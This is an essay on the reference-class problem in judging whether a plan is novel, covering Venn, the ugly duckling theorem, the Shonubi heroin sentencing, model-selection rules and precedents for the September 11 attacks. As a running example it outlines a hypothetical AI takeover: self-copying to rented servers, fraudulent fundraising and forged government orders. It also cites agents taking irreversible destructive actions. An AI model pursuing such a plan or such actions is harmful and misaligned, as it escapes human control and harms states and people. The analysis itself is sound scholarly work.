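# Reference-class problems in judging whether a plan is novel or precedented

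## What a reference class is and how the description of a plan decides whether it is new

A reference class is the set of past cases with which someone groups a new case to judge it. To estimate how likely a man of fifty is to reach sixty, an insurer looks up other men who had reached fifty and counts how many lived to sixty. The base rate is the share of cases in the class that had the outcome. Any case belongs to many reference classes, and these can give different probabilities for the same outcome. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

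The reference-class problem affects judgements of novelty as much as judgements of probability. A plan must be described before anyone can count its precedents, and a more detailed description fits fewer cases. The amount of detail is the level of description. At a given level, a plan is precedented if some earlier case fits the same description and novel if none does. People often call a plan novel or familiar without stating a level, which causes much of the disagreement over such verdicts.

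### Venn's Englishman

The English logician John Venn set out the problem in 1876 with an imaginary man called John Smith, who is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. In Venn's invented figures, 98 in 100 men of thirty live another year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer. All three figures are correct and apply to Smith. Studying Smith more closely does not settle which figure to use, because he has all three attributes and countless others.

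Venn thought the difficulty mild when one class contains the other, as men in general include Englishmen. The figures then seldom conflict badly, and one only has to decide how narrow a class to use. The difficulty is worse when the classes only partly overlap. In Venn's best-known example, Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis who is thinking of moving to Madeira. Nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living there, but nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit, so the two figures support opposite decisions about whether he should go.

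The two figures together don't determine whether Madeira would help or harm Smith. Suppose there are 1,000 Englishmen and 1,000 consumptives, and 100 men are both. Madeira harms 900 of the Englishmen and helps 900 of the consumptives. The 100 consumptive Englishmen could be the 100 Englishmen who escape harm, in which case Madeira helps every man like Smith. They could equally be the 100 consumptives who are harmed, in which case it harms every man like Smith. Venn granted that in practice anyone would guess that the state of a man's lungs matters more than his birthplace. That guess rests on medical knowledge that neither table contains.

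The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach named the reference-class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) quotes his 1949 observation that a single event may belong to "many reference classes, from which different probabilities will result." Höltgen's modern example is the actor Angelina Jolie, whose doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87 per cent. That figure presumably came from records of women with a particular genetic mutation. Doctors who grouped patients by other features could have given her a different number. Even people who agree on the class may get different probabilities, since two mortality tables for the same kind of person can differ.

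Höltgen, drawing on the philosopher Alan Hájek, separates two versions of the reference-class problem. The metaphysical version is a problem for theories that assign each event one true probability. The epistemic version is the practical question of which class to use when the choice changes the answer. Anyone who has to judge a plan faces the epistemic version, whatever they believe about true probabilities.

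### One plan at four levels

A takeover here means an event in which a small group or an AI system gains lasting control over a state or the world against the will of those who held it. In one hypothetical plan, an AI system copies itself to rented computers, earns money under false names, and then forges orders on a government's internal network until officials are in effect working for it. The table describes this plan at four levels. The counts are rough orders of magnitude, for illustration.

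| Level | Description of the plan | Earlier cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acquire resources and avoid detection | Many thousands: embezzlers, smugglers, spies, underground parties |
| 2 | Prepare in secret, then take control of a state from those who hold it | Hundreds, most of them coups |
| 3 | Do this mainly by capturing the channels through which the state gives orders | Dozens at most, depending on whether a radio station counts |
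| 4 | An AI system does this to one particular country by forging orders on its government's computer network | None |

Every row describes the same plan. A person can accurately call it precedented by using the description in the top row, or new by using the one in the bottom row.

The descriptions at the two ends of the table are also nearly useless as evidence, because almost any plan would get the same results. Almost any plan is new if it is described specifically enough. The burglary of a particular house by a particular man on a particular night has never happened before either, and no one finds that remarkable. Almost any plan also has precedents if it is described generally enough. Even a surprise party requires its organisers to acquire resources and avoid detection, so that description fits it as well.

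An empty class also has no usable base rate. Level 4 contains no attempts, so its base rate is zero successes divided by zero attempts, which is undefined. The fact that something has never happened does not show that it never works, because showing that would require a record of failures, and level 4 has none.

The table shows only one way to generalize the plan. It drops the AI system early and keeps the state as the target. A description could instead keep the AI system and drop the state, which gives a class such as "an AI agent does damage that nobody can undo." That class has members, since *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of language models that act through software tools, reports irreversible and destructive actions by such agents. These cases look nothing like coups. The two classes overlap, as Englishmen and consumptives do, and the plan falls in the overlap, where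 there are no records. If a plan has ten separate details and a description can include or omit each one, there are 1,024 possible descriptions, and any list of four levels is a selection from them.

### Why counting shared properties does not help

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that counting shared properties cannot show which things are most alike unless we restrict what counts as a property. Without such a restriction, we cannot choose a plan's reference class by taking the past cases that share the most properties with it. Watanabe called the result the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it makes a duckling and a swan exactly as similar as two swans.

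To prove this, suppose there are *n* distinguishable kinds of object. A property here is any way of dividing the kinds into those that have it and those that lack it. Each kind either has a given property or lacks it, so there are 2^*n* possible properties. When two kinds share a property, each of the other *n* − 2 kinds may still have it or lack it. Every pair of kinds therefore shares the same number of properties, 2^(*n*−2).

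If there are four kinds of plan (a bank robbery, a military coup, an AI takeover and a surprise party) and every set of these kinds counts as a property, there are 2⁴ = 16 properties, and any two kinds share 2² = 4. The coup and the AI takeover share one property that only they have (seizing a state, say), one that the robbery also has (breaking the law), one that the party also has but the robbery lacks, and one that all four have (needing secrecy). The AI takeover and the surprise party also share four, including the property of being either an AI takeover or a surprise party. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* shows that any two kinds share exactly a third of the properties that at least one of them has, however many kinds there are, so long as the number is finite.

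Most readers will reasonably object that "being either an AI takeover or a surprise party" is not a real property, but it is surprisingly hard to turn that objection into a rule. Blumson tries several ways of pruning the list of properties. Removing only the properties that nothing has doesn't change the number of properties each pair shares, since any shared property is one that something has. Keeping only the most specific properties leaves each kind with exactly one, which no other kind shares, so every pair is equally dissimilar. The philosopher David Armstrong proposed a list of intermediate length, but Blumson argues that it also leaves every pair with no shared properties.

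Blumson's own answer is to keep the long list and weight each property by how natural or important it is. Seizing a state can then count for a great deal and the gerrymandered property for almost nothing, which restores common sense. So the theorem shows that a bare count is useless and that comparisons depend on the weights, but not that all comparisons are arbitrary. This is little help in finding the right level of description, because setting the weights requires already knowing which details of the plan matter.

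In the 1960s and 1970s, a school of biologists known as numerical taxonomists tried to classify organisms without any theory, by measuring many traits and having a computer group the specimens that scored alike. *Similarity* (2010), an essay on classification in the sciences, reports that the groups changed when the researchers compared different combinations of traits, and that someone still had to decide how alike two specimens must be to go together. Bacteriologists tended to settle on 70 per cent, while other biologists chose 90, 95 or even 99, so the level of grouping depended on who set the threshold even though the measurements were sound.

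"Seven Strictures on Similarity," a 1970 essay by the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, calls similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack." Goodman's example is luggage at an airport. A bystander notices the shape and colour of the bags, the pilot cares about their weight, and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going. No two bags can be called the most alike until someone names the respects in which to compare them. The statement that an AI takeover is like a coup is incomplete in the same way. Both involve seizing power, but they differ in how one might stop them, since police can arrest a colonel but not an AI.

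Goodman doubted that importance could rescue the notion of likeness, because what is important changes with every context or interest. That is a serious worry for anyone who wants one measure of likeness for all occasions, but less of one for someone with a definite purpose, like the pilot.

### Four questions behind the word "novel"

Höltgen goes further and denies that the reference-class problem is really a problem. The argument rests on calibration, which requires the predicted probabilities for a given set of events to add up to the number that occur. A hundred forecasts of 60 per cent are calibrated if sixty of the events happen. Different ways of classifying cases can each be calibrated on different sets, so forecasters should choose the one likely to be calibrated on the set they care about. Venn's insurer could charge Englishmen one rate and consumptives another and break even on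 both groups.

This works well for insurers, who have thousands of customers. Höltgen concedes that it works less well for someone who makes only a few decisions with very high stakes, because calibration is a lot to hope for on so small a set. A takeover is a clear example. There is also no standard procedure to use instead. *Does calibration mean what they say it means (2024)*, a paper on risk scores for individuals, finds no general, usable method for picking the right class for a person, though statisticians and lawyers have proposed several rules. But Höltgen's advice to begin from the purpose still holds. People who ask whether a plan is novel usually want to know one of four things.

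When the question is whether the planner can carry out the plan, the details that matter are those that change what the planner has to know or do. Replacing one country with another of similar size may change very little, but replacing a colonel with an AI system changes a lot. The system cannot walk into a barracks, but it may be able to run many copies of itself. A precedent shows that someone with certain means once succeeded, so it applies to a new planner only to the extent that the new planner has similar means.

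Estimating how often such plans succeed requires a base rate, and so a class large enough to have one, with failures recorded as well as successes. Secret plans often leave no such record. Known embezzlers, for example, are mostly those who were caught, so a class whose description includes "avoid detection" will tend to be missing its most successful members. The level of description with the most cases may therefore have the least reliable success rate.

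When the question is whether the defenders are prepared, their own experience matters more than whether the plan has been tried elsewhere. A fraud that banks have known for decades may be new to a small charity, and it will work there. For this purpose, a plan is old if the precautions already in place would stop it, even if its author or target is unfamiliar. If they would not stop it, the existence of many similar cases elsewhere makes little difference.

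Whether a law, contract or company policy applies sometimes depends on whether something has happened before. How specifically to describe that thing then depends on the rule's wording and on who has the authority to interpret it. A judge or committee may choose a level of description that would be a poor guide to forecasting, and may have good reasons for doing so, such as giving people fair warning of what the rule forbids.

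One plan can consistently get different answers to these questions. The charity's fraudster is using a method that plainly works, has a long record, and will meet no resistance. The plan is therefore precedented with respect to the fraudster's ability but novel with respect to the charity's defences. Arguments go wrong when someone establishes one of these verdicts and then relies on the other.

### The argument that AI cannot do what has no precedent

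The following argument about AI depends on a judgment about whether a plan is new. It concerns learned systems, which are systems such as language models whose behaviour comes from training on examples. If the argument is sound, a whole class of fears about AI is misplaced.

1. Learned systems do well at tasks that have precedents in their training examples.
2. No AI system has ever carried out a takeover, so there are no examples of one to learn from.
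3. Practice cannot supply them. A chess program can play itself millions of times, because checkmate is easy to recognise, but nobody can rehearse the overthrow of a government in that way.
4. A system that planned a takeover would therefore have to work out in advance how an unfamiliar course of action would unfold. It would need to simulate the unfamiliar.
5. Learned systems lack that ability. So they cannot carry out a takeover.

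The fifth step has well-known defenders, including Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was chief AI scientist at Meta when he made the case in a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). LeCun said that language models "certainly can't plan" because they lack a world model, by which he meant something that predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. The prediction can leave out most of the world as long as it keeps what matters for the choice. For example, a person deciding how to build a table imagines the result of each step before cutting any wood. LeCun argued that a language model produces one word after another without planning the answer, and that text carries too little information for a system to acquire a world model by predicting words.

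According to Brown University's (2026) report on a lecture there, LeCun still regards language models as a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, and his new company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build world models instead. Other researchers disagree, and *Agentic Large Language Models* reviews evidence on both sides. As an example of the disputed ability in an animal, the survey cites the psychologist Edward Tolman's 1948 report that rats which had learned a maze could take shortcuts through it that they had never walked.

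The computer scientist Walid Saba makes a related argument, easily confused with this one, in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, written when GPT-4 was the leading language model. Saba argues that to do deliberate harm, a system must break its goal into subgoals and know that it has achieved one before it starts the next. Saba concludes that language models are harmless on their own, because they cannot tell what is now true in the world. This reasoning does not depend on novelty, so if it were correct, it would rule out a thoroughly familiar three-step plan as firmly as a takeover. Under the argument from precedent, by contrast, learned systems may carry out long and complicated plans, provided that the plans are of a kind they have encountered before.

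Because of that concession, the argument depends heavily on the level of description. The first premise is about tasks that have precedents, and the second is that a takeover has none. The inference holds only if "precedent" is meant at the same level in both. The second premise is true at level 4 of the table and false at level 1. The first premise would therefore have to hold at level 4 too, which means learned systems would have to need examples that match the task even in its actor, target and method.

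The usual reply is that each step is familiar. People have written a great deal about raising money, winning over officials, breaking into computers and hiding evidence, so a system trained on that writing has been trained on thousands of examples of each. Most human inventions also combine known parts in new ways. An experienced board game player does not have to relearn what dice and turns are to play an unfamiliar game.

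The reply also depends on an assumption about levels. Steps that are easy one at a time can interfere with each other. For example, money raised early in the plan may attract the attention that later stages have to avoid. Someone who relies on the familiarity of the steps must also hold that combining them is a familiar kind of task, or that a learned system can combine them even when it is not. Both sides can agree on all the historical facts and still disagree about how closely an example must match a task before a system can use it. Experiments can address this disagreement, for instance by giving a model a familiar puzzle with all the names changed.

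## The Shonubi sentencing: statistical rules for choosing a class

Philosophers, statisticians and lawyers have proposed several rules for choosing a reference class. The sentencing of Charles Shonubi, a heroin courier, in New York in the 1990s is a convenient case for testing them. The judge had to arrive at a number and had more expert help than most forecasters get, yet the appeal court rejected the result twice.

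### Eight trips and one seizure

Shonubi collected tolls on the George Washington Bridge for $12,000 a year. On 10 December 1991 he flew from Lagos to New York's Kennedy Airport via Amsterdam and gave a customs inspector inconsistent reasons for his travels. An X-ray showed foreign bodies in his gut, and he later passed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. Cardamone recounts in *United States v. Shonubi* (1993), the opinion on the first appeal, that Shonubi's passport showed five trips to Nigeria but his absences from work matched eight. Shonubi could not explain how he paid for eight air tickets at $900 or more each. The jury convicted him over the last trip, the only one charged. Jack Weinstein, the trial judge, found that he had smuggled heroin on all eight.

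The earlier trips mattered because federal sentencing guidelines tied the prison term to the weight of the drugs and counted drugs from related, uncharged trips as if a jury had convicted the defendant of carrying them. A first offender with 400 to 700 grams of heroin faced 78 to 97 months in prison, and one with 3 to 10 kilograms faced 151 to 188. Nobody had weighed the heroin Shonubi carried on the first seven trips.

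Judge Weinstein at first multiplied 427.4 grams by eight, the number of trips, and imposed a sentence of 151 months. The appeals court agreed that all eight were smuggling trips but rejected the multiplication. Judge Cardamone wrote that the government needed "specific evidence" of the quantity, such as drug records, admissions or live testimony.

Weinstein obtained the weights of heroin that officers had seized from 117 other Nigerian balloon swallowers at Kennedy Airport during the period of Shonubi's trips. The mean was 432.1 grams and the median 414.5, according to Newman's opinion on the second appeal in *United States v. Shonubi* (1997). David Boyum, the government's expert, had a computer pick seven of these couriers at random, add up their loads, and repeat this 100,000 times. From the results, he estimated a 75 per cent chance that Shonubi had carried more than 2,712.6 grams in total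 on his seven earlier trips.

The court-appointed experts thought that couriers learn to carry more. One of them, David Schum, packed a pound of powdered sugar into 103 balloons and considered what it would take to swallow them. The panel assumed that Shonubi had started with the smallest load among the 117 couriers and worked up to his final one. The table gives the resulting totals and the offence level (the guidelines' score for seriousness) for each. The second row is simple arithmetic from the couriers' mean.

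| Assumption about the seven earlier trips | Total for eight trips | Offence level |
|---|---|---|
| Same load as on the last trip | 3,419 g | 34 |
| Average load of the 117 couriers | 3,452 g | 34 |
| Load rising by equal steps | 1,930 g | 32 |
| Load rising more slowly | 1,479 g | 32 |
| Weinstein's own low estimates, each multiplied by the probability that Shonubi was smuggling on that trip | 2,110 g | 32 |
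| Earlier trips left out | 427 g | 28 |

Weinstein settled on a total between 1,000 and 3,000 grams. With two extra levels for Shonubi's perjury at trial, this brought the sentence back to 151 months. The appeal court threw it out again. Newman granted that the records of 117 other people arguably gave some basis for an estimate, but said they were not specific evidence of what Shonubi had done. He insisted on such evidence because the guidelines punished uncharged conduct as severely as proven conduct.

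Weinstein (1997) imposed a final sentence of 97 months in a further opinion, *United States v. Shonubi*. He called the shorter term just but the reasoning behind it wrong. The federal rules of evidence let a judge weigh anything that makes a relevant fact more or less probable, and Weinstein found no basis in them for a special category of "specific" evidence.

### Why couriers and not toll collectors

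In their 2001 article *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?*, Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson asked why the court had grouped Shonubi with Nigerian heroin swallowers at Kennedy Airport rather than with toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge. He belonged to both classes, and the average toll collector presumably imports no heroin.

The jury had already convicted Shonubi, which is part of the answer. The legal scholar Peter Tillers points out in a 2004 blog post, *Are You Burdened by Your Reference Classes?*, that Weinstein used the statistics to set the punishment, not to decide guilt. Someone who already knows that a trip was for smuggling has no use for the average over people who weren't smuggling. But this rules out only the least relevant classes. Weinstein could still have used swallowers of every nationality, couriers who owned their heroin (as Shonubi,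 when arrested, said he did), or couriers with a steady job.

Weinstein had already tried two classes. His first estimate relied on Shonubi's own eight trips, only one of which had a known weight. His second relied on 117 other couriers. The two averages differ by less than five grams, so it hardly mattered which class he used. The estimate fell below three kilograms only when the experts assumed that a courier's early trips differ from later ones. Neither class, as Weinstein defined it, separated early trips from later ones.

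### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but it leaves open how many cases make a statistic reliable. Shonubi's own trips are the narrowest class available, but one weighing is plainly too few. A judge following Reichenbach's rule would therefore use the data on the 117 couriers, unless somebody had figures for a narrower group, such as thirty couriers with steady jobs, in which case the judge would have to decide whether thirty is enough.

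Success rates make the difficulty easier to see. Suppose a plan has four close precedents, two of which succeeded (50 per cent), and 400 looser ones, 40 of which succeeded (10 per cent). The standard error of a rate *p* from *n* cases, which measures how far the rate is likely to be off through chance alone, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is 25 percentage points for the close cases and 1.5 for the looser ones.

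The 1.5 points do not include the error from using the wrong class. If plans closely like this one succeed 60 per cent of the time, the loose class's estimate is 50 points out, and even four million cases would not correct it. Four close cases would be a better guide, since they would typically miss by about 24 points. But if the true rate is 15 per cent, the loose class is only 5 points out, while the four close cases typically miss by 18. Which class gives the smaller error depends on the true rate, which the forecaster is trying to find out.

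The narrowest-class rule also assumes that the classes fit inside one another, but often they only overlap, as Venn's did. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, discuss a version of a well-known legal puzzle about gatecrashers at a rodeo. Of 1,000 attendees, only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 boy scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. His chance of having sneaked in is 99 per cent if he is classed as an attendee, 10 per cent as a scout and 33 per cent as a Canadian. The narrowest class he belongs to, Canadian scouts, contains only him.

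Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only 10 people paid in total, so one payer was both a scout and a Canadian. Alfred is the only Canadian scout, so he certainly paid. If there had been 11 payers, the figures would not determine whether he did. So we can sometimes learn more from the base rates of overlapping classes together than from any one of them, but only if we know the exact counts.

### The homogeneous class

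The American philosopher Wesley Salmon wanted a class to be homogeneous, meaning that no relevant factor divides it into parts with different base rates. A homogeneous class need not be narrow. If the day of the week makes no difference to how much couriers carry, the class can include couriers from every day instead of only Tuesday's. Salmon's rule therefore explains why occupation might not matter, while Reichenbach's does not.

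It is easier to show that a class fails this test than that it passes. If the court's experts were right that couriers learn with experience, the 117 couriers fail, because beginners and veterans would carry different average weights. Weinstein polled his fellow judges on whether smugglers start with small loads, which suggests that nobody had data on how much couriers carried on each successive trip.

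The couriers may also be a poor comparison for Shonubi's first seven trips, because he got through on those trips and officers had caught all 117 couriers. If heavier loads make capture more likely, the amounts seized overstate what couriers usually carry. Weinstein also asked the judges about this.

The defence's statistician, Michael Finkelstein, drew a related contrast between the balloons and the couriers. Even the figure of 427.4 grams was an extrapolation, because a chemist had weighed the heroin in only four of the 103 balloons. But the chemist chose those four at random, so they were likely to resemble the rest, whereas arrested couriers are not a random sample of all couriers.

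Roth and Tolbert observe that no finite amount of data can confirm that a class is homogeneous, because homogeneity must hold for every possible way of dividing the class. Some divisions will also look relevant by chance. An analyst who sorts the 117 couriers by twenty irrelevant traits, such as whether the passport number is odd, should expect about one of them to show a difference that passes the usual 5 per cent test of significance. Homogeneity describes an ideal class well, but anyone who wants to use it needs a further rule for deciding which apparent differences to believe.

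### Charging for added detail

Edward Cheng, a law professor, proposed a statistical rule for choosing a class. *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (2009) notes that courts often rely on statistics, for instance to value damaged property or to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If no principle favours one class over another, each side can pick whichever class helps it. The full essay, *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), applies the statistical theory of model selection, treating the choice of a class as the choice of a model. Grouping all couriers together is a model with one average, and separating beginners from veterans is a model with two.

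A model with more adjustable numbers always fits the existing data at least as well, partly because it also fits accidents that will not recur. In the 1970s the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how large this spurious improvement is on average, and his criterion subtracts it. The score is

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of quantities that the analyst estimates from the data, and *L* is the probability of the observed data under the fitted model. Lower scores are better. Each added quantity costs 2 points, so an extra division of the class is worth making only if it improves the fit by more than that.

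Suppose the four close cases in the earlier example are among the 400 precedents. A model with one success rate for all 400 has a misfit, −2 ln *L*, of 260.1. A model with one rate for the four close cases and another for the remaining 396 has a misfit of 255.9. Adding the penalties gives scores of 262.1 and 259.9. The second score is lower, so the criterion favours treating the close cases separately, and the estimate for the new plan is 50 per cent.

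That result is fragile, because the choice of class depends on a single outcome. If only one of the four close cases had succeeded, with the total still at 40, the second rate would improve the fit by only 0.7 points. That is less than the penalty for adding it, so the estimate would drop to 10 per cent. Akaike's derivation also assumes large samples, and there are only four close cases. The Bayesian information criterion, a widely used alternative, sets the penalty for each added quantity at the logarithm of the number of cases, which here is about 6 points, so it favours the single rate even when two of the four succeeded. From the same data, Akaike's criterion therefore puts the chance of success at 50 per cent and the Bayesian criterion puts it at 10 per cent.

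Model selection gives a reason not to treat toll collectors as a separate class. An analyst could add Shonubi to the couriers' data and give toll collectors their own average. But his load was so close to the couriers' mean that the extra parameter would barely improve the fit, and the gain would not offset the criterion's penalty for adding it. The criterion cannot assess the experts' theory of learning, because a model can only use details that someone has recorded.

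The method also depends on who writes the list of candidate models. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* discusses a difficulty that the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober raised about ad hoc uses of such criteria. A lawyer who has seen the results could propose that the rate is exactly 50 per cent in close cases and 9.6 per cent elsewhere. This model fits as well as the one with two estimated rates, but it incurs no penalty because it has no adjustable parameters. Forster and Sober replied that a more general theorem in Akaike's framework excludes such tricks. A simple precaution is to fix the list before anyone looks at the outcomes, but that is hard to enforce in a courtroom where both sides know which answer they want.

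### Selecting relevant features

The mathematician James Franklin replied to Cheng with another method in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (2010). He begins with a puzzle from AI research about Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists, and Republicans usually are not. Franklin proposes using data-mining techniques to find the features that help predict the outcome, then defining the class by all of those features and no others. Being a Quaker and being a Republican both bear on pacifism, so the right class for Nixon is Quaker Republicans.

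A feature that predicts the outcome by itself may add nothing once another is known. Roth and Tolbert retell an incident at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where a white woman handed her coat check to a Black member of the club, a historian, and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black, and few of its members were. But every attendant wore a uniform and the historian did not, so his race added no evidence that he worked there.

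Nationality may have played a similar part in Shonubi's case. A courier's nationality has no obvious effect on how much he can swallow, but it may indicate which supplier packed the balloons. If so, the supplier is the relevant feature, and the class should include couriers of other nationalities who used the same one. Tillers separately argues that society may reasonably refuse to draw even some accurate inferences from inherited attributes, because of the burdens those inferences place on people. A feature can therefore pass Franklin's test even though a court should not use it.

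Even when a forecaster selects only relevant features, too few cases may share all of them. Ten yes-or-no features divide couriers into 1,024 possible groups, so 117 couriers leave at least 907 groups empty. Similarly, a forecast about Nixon requires enough Quaker Republicans. If there are too few, the forecaster must drop a relevant feature or assume something about how the features combine, and cannot tell from the separate figures for Quakers and for Republicans which assumption is right.

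### Being right about many classes at once

Roth and Tolbert require a set of predictions to be right on average in many overlapping classes at once, rather than searching for a single class. Computer scientists call this condition multicalibration. Suppose a model assigns each courier a probability of carrying more than 400 grams. If its average prediction for Nigerian couriers is 60 per cent, about 60 per cent of them should be carrying that much. The same must hold for couriers with jobs, for those who changed planes in Amsterdam, and for every other class on a list drawn up in advance.

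An analyst can always build such a model. They start with any model, look for a class on the list where the average prediction is wrong, and shift the predictions for that class towards the truth. This may make the average wrong in another class, which then needs its own correction. But each correction reduces the model's squared error by at least some minimum amount, and squared error can't fall below zero, so the process must end.

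Two models might both pass every test on the list and still disagree about many individuals. Roth and Tolbert make those individuals a new class. Suppose one model gives each of 1,000 couriers a 40 per cent chance of carrying more than 400 grams, and another gives each of them 70 per cent. If 550 carry that much, both models are wrong by 15 percentage points. At any other count, one of them is wrong by more. So whenever two models disagree widely about many people, at least one model needs correcting for that class, and repeated corrections bring the two closer to agreement.

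Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 cases are enough to make two fairly good models agree to within 5 percentage points on 95 per cent of individuals, with 95 per cent confidence. This number does not grow with the amount of detail recorded about each person, which is a substantial advance on feature selection, where every added detail makes the groups smaller. It is a reasonable number of cases for a hospital predicting which patients will return, but it is about 290 times the number of couriers Weinstein had data on.

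Even with enough data, the guarantee covers most individuals but not any particular one, so Shonubi could be among the 5 per cent on whom the models still disagree. Roth and Tolbert acknowledge that their method does not resolve the problem for a single prediction, though they say large numbers of predictions make it milder.

### Whether there is a right class to find

The rules so far treat some classes as better than others for a given case. Alan Hájek argued in a 2007 paper, *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, that the need for a class is more fundamental, because it arises on every interpretation of probability that can guide anyone. Frequentists define a probability as the share of cases with an outcome, so they have to name the cases. The classical theory counts equally possible outcomes, so its users must first decide how to divide up the possibilities. Those who see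 probability as the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis get different answers when the evidence is stated differently. Others see it as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, so they must say what counts as repeating the set-up.

Subjectivists treat probabilities as degrees of belief. The most permissive of them accept any beliefs that are consistent with one another. This means they need no reference class, but it also means they cannot advise a judge on how much heroin Shonubi carried. Subjectivists who also require beliefs to match known frequencies have to say which frequencies, so they must still choose a reference class.

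Hájek concluded that probabilities are inherently relative to a class. Textbooks usually begin with unconditional probabilities and define the probability of *A* given *B* as P(*A* and *B*)/P(*B*). Hájek treats the conditional probability as the basic notion. On this view, there is no single probability that Shonubi carried more than three kilograms in all. The probability is at least 75 per cent given that his earlier loads were like random draws from the 117 couriers, and practically zero given either of the panel's learning curves. These statements are compatible because they assume different conditions. But the judge had to impose one sentence, so he had to decide which condition to rely on.

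Höltgen replies that choosing a class does not determine the probability, since forecasters who agree on the class may still consult different mortality tables. The Shonubi experts similarly calculated totals of 1,479 and more than 3,000 grams from the same 117 weights. Höltgen treats a probability as the output of a prediction method, which includes both a way of describing the case and a way of turning that description into a number. On this view nobody has to find the one true class, so Höltgen denies that the reference-class problem is real.

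Calibration is not enough in a criminal court, though it may satisfy an insurer. If Weinstein had sentenced every courier on the average load, the total weight used to set the sentences could have been exactly right, but couriers who carried little would have served time for heroin that others had carried. Newman's objection to relying on what 117 other people had done applies to this policy even if its totals are accurate.

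Höltgen's reply also relies on a method's past record as the reason to expect it to stay accurate. The paper gives a formula for how often such a record could mislead. If a method's predictions are too high by 20 points on average over a large population, the chance that its average error looks smaller than 5 points is at most about 10 per cent in a sample of 200 cases and at most 0.4 per cent in a sample of 500. Putting smaller samples into the same formula gives a limit of 27 per cent for 117 cases and 96 per cent for four, so a good record on four cases does almost nothing to rule out a bad method.

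### What a one-off plan supplies

Any of these rules requires many past cases with known outcomes and recorded details that are relevant to the forecast. How the cases came to light should not depend much on how they turned out. Weinstein had cases with drug weights, but he lacked the trip numbers and had no data on couriers who were not caught.

A forecaster judging the takeover plan described earlier, in which an AI system forges orders on a government's network, could start with the record of coups, which is long enough to give a base rate. But no coup on record had an AI planner, so this feature is the same in every row of the data. Adding a separate success rate for AI planners doesn't improve the fit and incurs Akaike's penalty of 2 points, so the model without it always scores better. Feature selection drops the feature for the same reason. This is not evidence that AI planners succeed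 about as often as human planners, because the methods would discard the feature even if AI planners were certain to succeed or certain to fail.

Multicalibration's failures are at least easy to see. It needs more cases as the rarest class on the list gets rarer, and no number of cases is enough for a class with no members.

The forecaster can instead rely on a theory of why coups succeed, as Venn relied on medical knowledge about lungs. If coups succeed because soldiers obey whoever seems to be in command, a colonel's physical absence may not matter much. Roth and Tolbert allow this kind of reasoning but add that such a theory also has to be checked against data, and that several theories may fit the data equally well.

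Some steps of the plan do have data. Companies often send their own staff fake phishing emails and count how many people click, so a forecaster could choose a class for the phishing step by any of the rules above. Multiplying the success rates of the separate steps gives the rate for the whole plan only if success at one step doesn't change the chances at the next. An official who has obeyed one forged order may be easier to fool with a second, or may mention the first to a colleague and expose both. Records of each step on its own don't show which is more likely.

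## The September 11 attacks: a new kind of attack or one with many precedents

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al Qaeda, the Islamist group led by Osama bin Laden, seized four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, outside Washington. The fourth crashed in a Pennsylvania field after its passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died. Officials later said that nobody could have predicted such an attack, while an official inquiry blamed the government for a failure of imagination. Much of this disagreement comes from describing the attacks at different levels of generality, rather than from different views of what people knew beforehand.

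### Five descriptions of the attacks

Most of the known precedents appear in *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report on the attacks. The table groups them by description, with some details from another chapter, *Counterterrorism Evolves*.

| Level | Description | Cases before September 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terrorists try to kill a large number of people | Many, including the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in East Africa |
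| 2 | Hijackers seize an airliner | Scores since the 1960s |
| 3 | Attackers kill themselves in order to kill others | Many, including truck bombings and the boat that struck the warship USS *Cole* in 2000 |
| 4 | Someone uses an aircraft as a weapon | A few attempts and several plots, rumours and exercises |
| 5 | Hijackers fly airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon | None |

The first three classes overlap, but none contains another. Many hijackings ended without bloodshed, and suicide attackers had mostly used trucks. The 2001 attacks belonged to all three classes, but very few earlier cases did.

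Most of the argument is about level 4. In 1974 Samuel Byck tried to seize a plane at an airport near Baltimore and make its pilots crash it into the White House. Police shot him before the plane left the ground, and he then killed himself. In 1994 a private plane crashed on the White House lawn. That December, four Algerian militants hijacked an Air France airliner in Algiers and murdered three passengers before French commandos stormed the plane in Marseille. The hijackers had placed explosives around the cabin, but all four died and could not be questioned about their plan. The Commission thought they most likely meant to blow the plane up over Paris but might have meant to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. The case is a close precedent for 2001 only if they planned a crash; otherwise it belongs with airliner bombings.

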